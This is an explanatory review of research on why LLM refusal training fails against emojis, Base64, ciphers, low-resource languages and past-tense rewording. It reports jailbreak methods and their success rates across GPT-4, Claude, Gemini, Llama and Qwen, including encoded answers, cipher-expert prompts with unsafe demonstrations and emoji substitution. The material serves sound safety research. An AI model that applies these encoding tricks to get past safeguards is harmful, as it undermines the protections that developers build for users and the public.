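# Why safety training generalises poorly to emojis and other unusual input encodings

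## How language models read emojis and learn to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English will sometimes answer it if the user replaces a few words with emojis, enciphers the text or translates it into a language that is scarce on the web. These are all encodings, meaning ways of writing a request other than plain words in a language that the training data cover well. A common explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that the model's abilities extend to the unusual form but its safety training does not. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how a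 model learns to refuse and what an emoji is converted into before it reaches the model.

### Training a model to answer, then to refuse

Developers train chat models for several objectives at once, including language modelling, instruction following and safety (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). Language modelling comes from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives text from a vast corpus as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, each represented by a number. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Nobody sorts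 the corpus by purpose, so it mixes recipes, court judgments, program code, chat messages full of emojis and strings of Base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), and a large model learns something about each.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question, it may produce five more questions, as in a web quiz, instead of an answer. Instruction tuning trains it to answer. People or another model write requests with good answers, and the developer runs the same next-token training on these pairs.

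Safety training uses similar methods on different data. In the supervised part, the model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes the opening words of a refusal likely after such a request. In preference training, the model writes two answers to one request, and a person or another model picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference in scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so raters should prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. Further training then makes the chat model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Raters favour refusals for harmful requests and useful answers for harmless ones, because a model can also fail by refusing too much, which is called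 over-refusal.

Safety training has had a large effect on how models respond to ordinary text. OpenAI reported, as quoted by Wei and colleagues, that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But the model learns to refuse from examples, and the developer does not directly control how far refusal generalises beyond them. Wei and colleagues point out that the safety data are smaller and less varied than the pretraining data, and they think it likely that the safety data contain nothing as unnatural as a request in Base64. This last point is an inference, since companies seldom publish their safety data in full and Wei and colleagues ran their attacks through an ordinary chat interface, without access to the training sets.

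### What becomes of a cake emoji

A language model receives an emoji as encoded text, not as a picture. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The code point for the cake emoji, 🍰, is U+1F370, which is 127,856 written in hexadecimal (base 16). *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 17.0 of the standard has 3,953 emojis. Some combine several code points. One family emoji has seven, four for a man, a woman, a girl and a boy and three for the invisible joining characters between them (*17 UNICODE UTF 8 EMOJIS*, a programming guide).

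Computers store code points as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and 98.5% of websites follow the same rule for doing so, UTF-8, according to Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. The rule spends one byte on an unaccented English letter, two on é, three on a Hindi, Thai or Chinese character and four on a typical emoji, as a table in *Bong Context* (2026) shows. A four-byte character has a fixed template with 21 free binary digits, and the code point fills the gaps:

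```
Code point 1F370:       000   011111   001101   110000
UTF-8 template:    11110___ 10______ 10______ 10______
Filled in:         11110000 10011111 10001101 10110000
In hexadecimal:          F0       9F       8D       B0
```

The word "cake" also takes up four bytes, one for each letter (63 61 6B 65), so it is the same size in storage as the emoji. But the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model receives it, processes the two differently.

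Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (this sense of "encoding" is unrelated to disguised requests). *Chapter 42*, part of a university course, traces the method to a 1994 file-compression scheme and runs it on a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" five times and "widest" three times. The program starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols into a new symbol. The letters "e" and "s" are adjacent eight times, so the first merge creates "es". The next four create "est", "est" with an end-of-word marker, "lo" and "low". After nine merges, "newest" is one symbol, while the rarer "widest" is still in four pieces: "w", "i", "d" and the ending "est".

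Developers of large models run the same procedure on an enormous corpus, usually starting from the 256 possible bytes. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) estimates that the resulting vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* notes that the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o has 200,019 tokens, including " Congressional" with the space before it. A common word such as "cake" usually becomes a single token, but an emoji does so only if its four bytes appear together often enough in the text used to build the tokeniser.

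In cl100k_base, the GPT-3.5 Turbo tokeniser that OpenAI has published in its tiktoken library, the rocket emoji takes three tokens (9468, 248 and 222), according to *chatgpt tokens and unicode* (2025). The emoji is four bytes long, so one token must cover two bytes, most plausibly F0 9F, the pair with which most emojis begin. The test file of *splintr 0.9.1*, an open-source tokeniser library, gives "Hello 🌍 World!" as six tokens: one for "Hello", three for the globe and the space before it, one for " World" and one for the exclamation mark. The cake emoji also starts with F0 9F, so it probably splits in much the same way, unless the tokeniser has a longer merge for it.

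Tokenisers differ, so how one model splits an emoji is only a guess at how another will. Firestone and colleagues sort tokenisers into two types. Byte-level tokenisers, which OpenAI has used since GPT-2 and which Qwen and Llama 3 also use, allow a token to be any run of bytes, including part of a character. Byte-fallback tokenisers, used by Mistral, Gemma and the first two generations of Llama, allow only whole characters and strings of them, plus a token for each single byte as a last resort, so a four-byte emoji becomes either one token or four. Developers also sometimes change tokenisers between releases. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who maintains token-counting tools, reports that Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.7, whereas an outside experiment found identical token counts for seven OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.

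Splitting an emoji loses no information, because the bytes together still identify exactly one character. But a fragment such as F0 9F has no meaning of its own. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and its later layers have to combine the fragments' vectors into a representation of cake. The plain word "cake" starts with a single vector that already represents most of its meaning.

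### What each form of input preserves

Studies use several quite different kinds of unusual input, and the differences affect what a test can show. The examples in the table use a harmless request for a cake recipe, or just the word "cake".

| Form | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji in place of a word | How do I bake a 🍰? | Suggested |
| Emoji as decoration | How do I bake a cake? 🎉 | Words exact, tone may shift |
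| Typed emoticon | How do I bake a cake? :-) | Words exact, tone may shift |
| Base64 | Y2FrZQ== | Exact |
| Cipher (here ROT13) | pnxr | Exact, given the rule |
| Language with little training data | ikhekhe (Zulu) | As close as the translation |

Base64 rewrites every three bytes as four characters from a fixed alphabet, and ROT13 shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet. Both are reversible, so a reader who knows the rule can recover the original text exactly. Some ciphers are well known enough for a model to have seen them in pretraining, but a model must first be taught the rule for an invented one.

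Unlike Base64, emojis have no fixed decoding rule. Emojipedia's *Cake* entry describes a slice of strawberry shortcake that can stand for a birthday or for cake in general, depending on the sentence around it. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people read the same emoji differently, partly because its design varies across phones and websites. The design can also change while the code point stays the same. Emojipedia reports that the social network X changed its water pistol back into a firearm. In *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, Cui, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests with emojis, and people then reviewed the results and corrected those whose meaning had drifted, a step that Base64 doesn't require.

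The same study separates emojis that replace sensitive words from emojis that only surround them. Surrounding emojis leave every word of the request in place, so a missing word cannot explain a failure. Tone may explain it, since a party popper or a game controller can make a task look playful. Emoticons such as :-) also mostly affect tone, but they consist of ordinary one-byte punctuation characters, so they avoid the byte fragments that emojis produce.

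Languages with little training data are an odd case because a Zulu speaker who writes in Zulu is not disguising anything, and Zulu conveys meaning as fully as English does. But the model has seen little Zulu, and in tests that rely on machine translation, the translation can alter the request. Non-English text can also be split into many tokens, as emojis can. In *Chapter 42*, the GPT-2 tokeniser uses 31 tokens for a 15-character Chinese sentence, even though Chinese is not a neglected language.

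### Measuring failure

AdvBench is a standard set of 520 harmful requests on 32 topics. Cui and colleagues rewrote all of them with emojis and gave both the plain and the emoji versions to seven models. The plain version is the baseline, which shows how often a model answers harmful requests even without emojis. GPT-4o gave no top-severity answers to the plain requests, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 7.69% of them, so for Gemini only a rise above that rate would be evidence of an emoji effect. Wei and colleagues limited their larger set of 317 requests to ones that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined in plain form, so the baseline for those two models is zero.

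Researchers then have to judge the answers. People can read every answer, but this is slow, and Wei and colleagues ran only their most effective attacks on the larger set because of the cost of queries and annotation. A keyword search for stock refusal phrases costs almost nothing but is crude. Cui and colleagues show an answer from Llama 3 8B that opened with a compliant "Here's" and then left out the detail the user had asked for. A keyword search would count this as a failure to refuse, just as it would a full set of instructions. For their main results, they used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). A model judge can assess the content of thousands of answers, but it also makes mistakes. Cui and colleagues cite work by Z. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) in which emojis made judge models worse at spotting harm. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models under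 test, so it graded its own answers.

Two rates recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that draw an unsafe answer, with "unsafe" meaning whatever the judge takes it to mean. The harmfulness ratio is stricter:

harmfulness ratio = 100 × (answers with a score of 5) ÷ (all answers)

An answer with a score of 4 does not raise the ratio. For tests in several languages, Cui and colleagues used a subset of fifty requests, so a single answer can change the ratio by two percentage points.

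Neither rate accounts for replies that try to answer but don't address the request. If a user asks how to freeze a 🍰 and the model explains how to plan a birthday party, it has neither refused nor helped. Wei and colleagues class such replies as "unclear", separate from refusals and on-topic answers. The class covers both requests the model failed to understand and replies that drifted off topic. When the request is harmful, the same mistake produces harmless text, which is no evidence that safety training worked.

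In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 harmful requests in an unusual encoding, refuses 40, answers 10 unsafely and misreads 50. The attack success rate is 10%, but a keyword search that counts every response except a refusal as a success would report 60%. The model unsafely answered 10 of the 50 requests it understood, and this 20% rate is the best of the three measures of whether refusal carries over to the encoding. If a later model misread nothing and refused the same proportion of the requests it understood, the attack success rate would double to 20%, even though refusal carried over equally well. The 20% rate also assumes that all 40 refusals came from understanding the requests, but a model may refuse a text merely because it looks strange.

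An outright refusal and a confused reply both score at or near 1 on the five-point scale, so a model can have a low harmfulness ratio either because it recognises harm in emojis or because it cannot tell what they mean.

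## Why refusal may cover fewer inputs than understanding does

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety training can fail in two ways. In mismatched generalisation, it doesn't reach some inputs that the model can read. In competing objectives, something else the model has learned outweighs it. A single prompt can involve both, as in the best-known experiments with Base64 and ciphers.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

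Competing objectives arise when a prompt puts the model's training goals in conflict. Suppose a user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, so instruction tuning makes the model likely to write it. Pretraining then makes an answer more likely than a refusal, because refusals seldom follow such an opening in ordinary text. To check that the phrase itself mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a bare greeting, and the number of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 fell from 7 of 32 to 2.

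In mismatched generalisation, no other goal has to compete with refusal, because the model never learned to refuse that kind of input. This happens only when the model learned to read the input's form in pretraining and its instruction-following carries over to that form but its refusal does not. If the model can't read the form, it gives a confused reply, and if refusal does carry over, it refuses as it would in plain English.

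Wei and colleagues' theory applies to more than disguised text. Their candidates for inputs that a model can understand but may not have learned to refuse include Base64, ROT13 and Morse code, but also synonyms for sensitive words, unusual output formats and a harmful request buried among many random ones. The buried requests were in plain English, and they drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 on 14 of 32 requests and from Claude v1.3 on 15, more than Base64 did.

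Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself, which rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour even during safety training, so a larger model or more data would not remove the conflict. A gap in coverage seems easier to close, because developers can add examples of the missing form, but a larger model also learns to read more forms, and refusal may not cover them. For example, Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but GPT-5 might, and would then need safeguards there too.

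They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter built on a weaker model cannot flag a Base64 request if that model cannot decode Base64.

Although more inputs are now exposed, encodings are not the main problem. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and also tests eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It lists three predominant ways of getting unsafe behaviour from modern models: role play, prompt injection (planting instructions in the text a model processes) and automated search for strings that break refusal. Wei and colleagues gave role play as an example of competing objectives. Developers may have closed the gaps for well-known encodings, or newer models may extend refusal to them on their own, but a ranking of attacks doesn't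 show which.

### What the Base64 and cipher tests found

Wei and colleagues ran their main test on 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from a set by Anthropic's testers. They tried 30 methods, including a plain control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the replies by hand. Four of these vary the form of the request and the form of the answer separately. The figures are the share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

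| In Base64 | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain text) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Request only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Request and answer | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

In the bottom row, which is the result people usually cite, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests unsafely and Claude answered 12, against one and none in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one unsafely, but 91% of its replies were unclear and it also failed on a harmless control request in Base64, so its low count was not due to caution. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 was Wei and colleagues' main evidence that a vulnerability can appear as models improve.

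The second row is a closer match for emojis, since people who write to a model in emojis usually want an answer in words. GPT-4 answered about three of the 32 requests unsafely, compared with one in plain text, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude answered none unsafely. GPT-4 declined 28 of the encoded requests, so either its refusals extended to Base64 or it was declining text that looked suspicious. In a further variant, apparently the encoded text with no instructions around it, GPT-4 gave five unsafe answers and Claude gave one, so the input form may have had some effect. But most of the effect in the bottom row appeared only when the answer was also in Base64.

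The form of the answer may matter so much because the part already written guides whether the model refuses, as Wei and colleagues suggest. The cheerful opening phrase works the same way. A model that has to write Base64 cannot begin with its usual words of apology. If so, much of the success of Base64, the standard example of mismatched generalisation, comes from blocking the usual start of a refusal.

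The results differed for ROT13, where GPT-4 misread or drifted away from 20 of the 32 requests, refused seven and answered five unsafely. Those five were 16% of all the requests, but 42% of the twelve that got a clear response. We would expect this if GPT-4 could partly read ROT13 but had hardly learned to refuse requests written in it. However, twelve requests are very few, and no version of the test separated the input from the output.

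Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, tested more ciphers with a more elaborate prompt. The prompt told the model it was a cipher expert, explained the cipher and included three enciphered sample exchanges with unsafe answers. People judged whether 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant. In a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, 94% of GPT-4's replies passed and none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. On requests about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 73.4% of the time in the Caesar cipher and 55.3% in Morse code. The rate was zero in plain English and 1.0% in plain English with the unsafe samples.

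Yuan and colleagues' own controls weaken the seemingly strong case these figures make. When they kept the unsafe samples and the role description, which mentioned a cipher, but wrote everything in ordinary English, GPT-4 still answered unsafely 70.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the role description mentioned English instead, so mentioning a cipher had about as much effect as using one. They also kept the ciphers and replaced the unsafe samples with harmless ones. The unsafe rate fell to 25.6% for Caesar and 39.7% for Morse, and from 68.3% to 2.0% for text written as ASCII codes (the numbers that computers use for letters). The remaining Caesar and Morse rates are better evidence for a real gap in refusal than the headline figures, although the role description was still there and the model was still answering in cipher.

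Claude 2 is an exception. In a smaller test with ASCII codes, 96% of its replies were valid and none were unsafe. A model can evidently understand an unusual encoding and keep its safeguards, so the third condition for mismatched generalisation must be shown separately for each model and encoding.

Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers that could not have occurred in pretraining, by randomly mapping letters of the alphabet to one another and by substituting Chinese characters. These ciphers did not work even with more than ten sample exchanges in the prompt. They conclude that models rely on what they learned in pretraining to handle ciphers that work letter by letter. This supports the first condition, that a model must understand the input before there can be a gap. It can't explain the gap, since under any theory a model can't give an unsafe answer to a request it doesn't understand.

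This limit does not apply to codes that replace whole words. Handa and colleagues (2024), cited by Yuan and colleagues, got past refusal with word-for-word codes they had invented. An emoji that stands for a word is closer to such a code than to a scrambled alphabet, and models have seen most emojis in pretraining. Invented codes are also useful because a researcher can teach one to a model and know exactly which examples its safety training contained. Wei and colleagues could not know this about GPT-4 or Claude, and they call their confirmation of the theory indirect.

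### Other reasons why emojis might weaken refusal

Even if a model refuses less often when a request contains emojis, missing safety data is only one possible cause. Emojis may make the request unclear or make it look playful, or refusal may weaken whenever the wording changes, with or without emojis. How unsafe answers should be expected to differ from those to the same request in plain text depends on the explanation.

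| Explanation | Emoji replaces a key word | Emoji only added | Base64 request, plain answer | Reworded plain English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety data | More, if safety data lack emojis | More, if safety data lack emojis | More, if the model reads Base64 | More, if safety data lack the wording |
| Ambiguity | More, along with partial and off-topic replies | Little change | Little change | Little change |
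| Playful tone | More, if the emoji is playful | More, if the emoji is playful | Little change | More, if the wording is playful |
| Any rewording | More | Little change | More | More, to a similar degree |

Some emojis are ambiguous. Cui and colleagues give the example of money with wings, which can mean transferring money or earning it. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026) favours ambiguity as an explanation because many replies to emoji prompts were only partial answers. But ambiguity alone does not easily explain a fully unsafe answer. A model that gives a detailed answer to a harmful emoji request must have settled on the harmful meaning at some point, just as a model that gives good instructions for slicing a 🍰 must have understood that the emoji meant cake. The explanation therefore needs a further step. For example, the model may have been unsure of the meaning when it began its answer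 and settled on one only while writing.

Emojis may also weaken refusal by making a request seem playful, since a model might treat a joking request as less serious. Researchers could test this by adding playful emojis to some requests and neutral ones to others, without changing the words. They would also need to test playful requests without emojis, because if those bypass refusal equally often, emojis are only one way of setting the tone. This explanation is closer to competing objectives than to missing training data, since the model would be matching the user's tone at the expense of caution.

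The idea that any rewording weakens refusal has the most direct evidence, and that evidence doesn't depend on encodings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, much as "How do I bake a cake?" might become "How did people bake cakes?". They allowed 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, and to 65% with a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B. A single attempt already gave 57%, so the repeated attempts explain only part of the increase.

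*SORRY-Bench* (2024) altered each of 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, such as using unusual dialects or technical terms, or translating it into languages with little training data. How often models complied varied significantly with the alteration.

However, the past-tense results suggest that the kind of rewording matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate was 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense. Past-tense rewording can also turn a request into a question about history, so some of the effect may come from a change in meaning. A study of emojis therefore needs two baselines, the plain request and a paraphrase in ordinary words that changes as much of the text as the emojis do.

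Andriushchenko and Flammarion regard the past tense as a case of mismatched generalisation. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of 5% refusals of past-tense requests and 95% ordinary conversations. The attack success rate on unseen requests fell from 74% to zero, while over-refusal, measured on harmless requests about similar topics, rose from 3% to 22%. The result suggests that the model could recognise harm in past-tense requests but had lacked examples of refusing them.

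Andriushchenko and Flammarion's work also raises a difficulty for the theory of mismatched generalisation. Citing earlier studies, they report that refusal training carries over from English to other languages and to some encodings. Yet it was weak against English requests in the past tense, which look much closer to typical safety data to a human reader than the same requests in another language do. They suggest that models represent a concept in much the same way across languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If this is right, a text's appearance does not show whether safety training covers it. An emoji may look unusual and still lead to nearly the same internal representation as the word it replaces, in which case refusal should survive. Without an independent measure of an input's distance from the safety data, mismatched generalisation risks explaining everything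 after the fact, because one can call any successful attack "outside the safety data" and any failed one "inside".

### Refusal in the first few words

None of these explanations accounts for why a small change to a request can make a refusal disappear altogether. One possible reason is that safety training mostly changes how an answer starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The paper uses 330 harmful instructions to compare chat models with the pretrained models they were made from. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. But when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.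 The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make the opening likely.

To test whether chat models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Consistent with this, when they supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

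Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, add that stock refusals have little to do with what the user asked. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening to its replies to harmless requests appeared in about 1% of them. They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with one fixed, unrelated sentence. In each case, the model learned the response within roughly 100 training steps and also gave it to new harmful requests. The study examined why later training erases refusals and did not test encodings. Still, a model that has learned to attach a fixed string to a coarse signal of harm has little else to trigger a refusal if an emoji or a cipher weakens that signal.

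Shallow alignment therefore complements the other explanations more than it competes with them. It concerns position in the answer, so by itself it doesn't explain why a cake emoji should affect the first token differently from the word "cake". It does help explain how small causes can have large effects. If the model decides between refusing and answering almost entirely in its first few tokens, a modest drop in the probability of "I cannot" can turn a full refusal into a full answer. It also suggests that encoding the answer should matter, which the Base64 results partly support. But GPT-4 gave two unsafe answers in 32 when only the answer was encoded, so disrupting the opening was not enough on its own either.

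Several papers try to explain mathematically why training stops at the opening. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers a model that minimises the expected harm of its answers plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. The amount that token t reveals about harm is

I_t = E[(h_t − h_(t−1))²]

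Young proves that the training signal at position t is at most a constant times the square root of I_t. Suppose an answer is harmless (0) if it opens with a refusal and harmful (1) otherwise, and the two openings are equally likely. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it, so I_1 is 0.25. Later tokens don't change expected harm, so I_t is zero at those positions and training has no effect on them.

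Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar result from a different assumption. A pretrained model is already confident about how to continue a refusal once it has begun, so it learns little from the later tokens of a sample refusal. Their proof requires the probability of each later token to be close to 1. In the Llama models they measured, it was around 0.5, which they see as support for a softer version of the claim. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise attribute the problem to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on.

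The training procedure also affects how shallow the result is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training with a staged order of examples, which suppressed unsafe text far into the answer. Averaged over three models, mean suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 under standard training to 9.0. This seems to conflict with Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well one optimises them. But Young's proof concerns answers that the model generates itself, while preference training often uses a fixed set of good and bad answers.

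The more important limit for encodings is that Young's setup defines harm as a function of the answer alone, with the prompt either absent or fixed. The theorem shows where in an answer the training signal falls, but it doesn't cover how refusal carries over from one way of writing a request to another.

### Whether safety is harder to transfer than skill

More generally, safe behaviour may be harder to extend to new situations than competence is, whatever the training method. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, because the right way to do a task safely changes more abruptly from task to task than the right way to do it without regard for safety. If two delivery addresses are close together, the shortest routes to them are usually similar. But if one address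 is near a danger zone, the safe routes may be very different, and an agent that has learned one is poorly prepared for the other.

They prove a version of this for a standard problem in control engineering. A system has a state x, which a controller influences through an action u at each step while disturbances w push it around:

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets how costly each kind of deviation is, and a further fixed matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. For every Q there is a best ordinary controller and a best safe one, where "safe" means doing as well as possible under the worst disturbances. Slutzky and colleagues compare how steeply the two controllers change with the task. They measure this by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. Their theorem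 is

Lip(safe) ≥ c · Lip(ordinary), where c = α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the extreme values of A, B and R align. If α and ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖ are both 1, then c is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as steep as the ordinary one. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, c is 0.83, so the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller is steeper.

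The proof makes three assumptions. The system must settle quickly when left alone, which in this example means that ‖A‖ is below about 0.26. The matrices must be symmetric and give the same product in either order. They must also meet a milder technical condition on how their values line up. The proof does not cover the link between a steep function and poor generalisation, for which Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier learning theory. In simulations that broke the three assumptions, they still found the safe controller to be steeper.

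In their one test with language models, they trained Llama 3.2 1B to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks, once with safety requirements (such as warning the user about an invalid email address) and once without. On familiar tasks, its imitation error was about the same in both cases, 16.5 with the requirements and 15.8 without. On new tasks, the error was 25.9 with them and 16.9 without. The comparison supports their claim for this kind of task, but it covers a single small model that learned only by imitation.

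Applying the result to emojis or Base64 requires extra steps that nobody has proved. Slutzky and colleagues vary the task, whereas "How do I bake a 🍰?" is the same task as "How do I bake a cake?" and differs only in how the model gets from the text to its meaning. The safe behaviour they study is also elaborate. A stock refusal is almost the simplest output a model can learn, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fixed strings shows, though deciding when to refuse is harder.

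Two requests that differ by a single word may need opposite responses, so the decision to refuse has to change sharply between similar inputs, whereas the content of a helpful answer can change gradually. If an emoji slightly shifts the model's internal representation of a request, a cake recipe would stay much the same, but the model could comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise have only narrowly refused. This would account for a gap between understanding and refusal even when the safety data contain some emojis. The explanation depends on encodings moving harmful requests towards the harmless side inside the model, and there is some evidence that they do. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that signs of harm emerged in later layers of Llama 3 8B, and less distinctly, when the request was transformed.

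## Tests of emoji prompts on chat models

The largest published test of emojis on chat models is by Cui and colleagues, who gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 emoji versions of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. They also tested the rewritten requests without the emojis. Comparing the two results gives an estimate of how much of the effect comes from the emojis and how much from the new wording around them, and this split differs greatly between models.

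### Taking the emojis out again

Cui and colleagues compared four versions of each request. For a harmless request, they might look like this:

| Version | Harmless equivalent |
|---|---|
| Original | Give me a recipe for a birthday cake |
| With emojis | 🎉 Describe how a cook makes a 🎂 |
| Emojis turned into words | Party: describe how a cook makes a birthday cake |
| Emojis deleted | Describe how a cook makes a |

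In an example from Cui, Feng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *When 😊 Turns Hostile*, replacing the emojis with words does not restore the original request. The sentence keeps its new structure, and the replacement words are milder than the original ones. This version is therefore close to the paraphrase baseline that an emoji study needs. Deleting the emojis leaves gaps where key words stood.

The next table gives each version's harmfulness ratio as a percentage. The last column gives the share of the increase over the original that remains when words replace the emojis, calculated as (words − original) ÷ (emojis − original).

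| Model | With emojis | As words | Deleted | Original | Increase remaining as words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.2 | 55.2 | 21.9 | 7.7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.0 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.8 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 76% |

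Replacing the emojis with words removes about four-fifths of the increase for GPT-4o and more than nine-tenths for Llama 3 8B, so most of the effect in these two models depends on the emojis themselves. Deleting the emojis lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratio to 21.9%, but the model answered almost as often when words conveyed the same information. For that model, the emoji rewriting worked mostly as a paraphrase, much like the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried. Qwen2.5-72B kept at least three-quarters of its increase whether the emojis were replaced with words or deleted, so most of its increase seems to come from the rewording.

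Across the seven models, the ratio averages 50.1% with emojis, 25.3% when words replace the emojis, and 1.5% for the original requests. The emojis and the rewording each account for about half of the increase, so a study that compared emoji requests only with the originals would overstate the effect of emojis about twofold. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for requests disguised as mathematics. Fixed rules for adding symbols gave attack success rates of 0% to 22% on four models, against baselines of 3% to 10%. Requests reworded by a language model reached 52% on GPT-5, the most resistant model.

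Deleting the emojis is a less useful control than replacing them with words, because deletion also removes meaning. GPT-4's harmfulness ratio was about the same with words as with gaps, but its mean score on the five-point scale was 1.77 with words and 2.73 with gaps. Excluding answers that scored 5, the mean was about 1.1 with words, which is close to uniform refusal, and 2.3 with gaps. GPT-4 seems to have answered many of the incomplete sentences by guessing their subject. It could sometimes guess correctly because the remaining words may still hint at wrongdoing, as they do in the preprint's example.

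Cui and colleagues also replaced the sensitive words in 100 harmful requests directly with related emojis and asked four models whether the emojis conveyed harmful intent. GPT-4o recognised it in 87% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81%, Qwen2.5-7B in 65% and Llama 3 8B in 41%. The models' harmfulness ratios fall in the same order, from 65.8% for GPT-4o to 28.5% for Llama 3 8B. Mismatched generalisation would produce this pattern, since a model that reads emojis better can answer more of the requests it fails to refuse. But four models are very few, and the question already suggested harm. There were no harmless emoji requests for comparison, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o would have reported harm where there was none.

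### Replacing words and adding decoration

Cui and colleagues compared word-replacing emojis with decorative ones by removing one kind at a time from a subset of fifty requests. The figures are again harmfulness ratios in per cent.

| Model | Both kinds | Decorative only, words restored | Word-replacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 40 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 36 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64 | 56 | 58 |
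| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68 | 54 | 54 |
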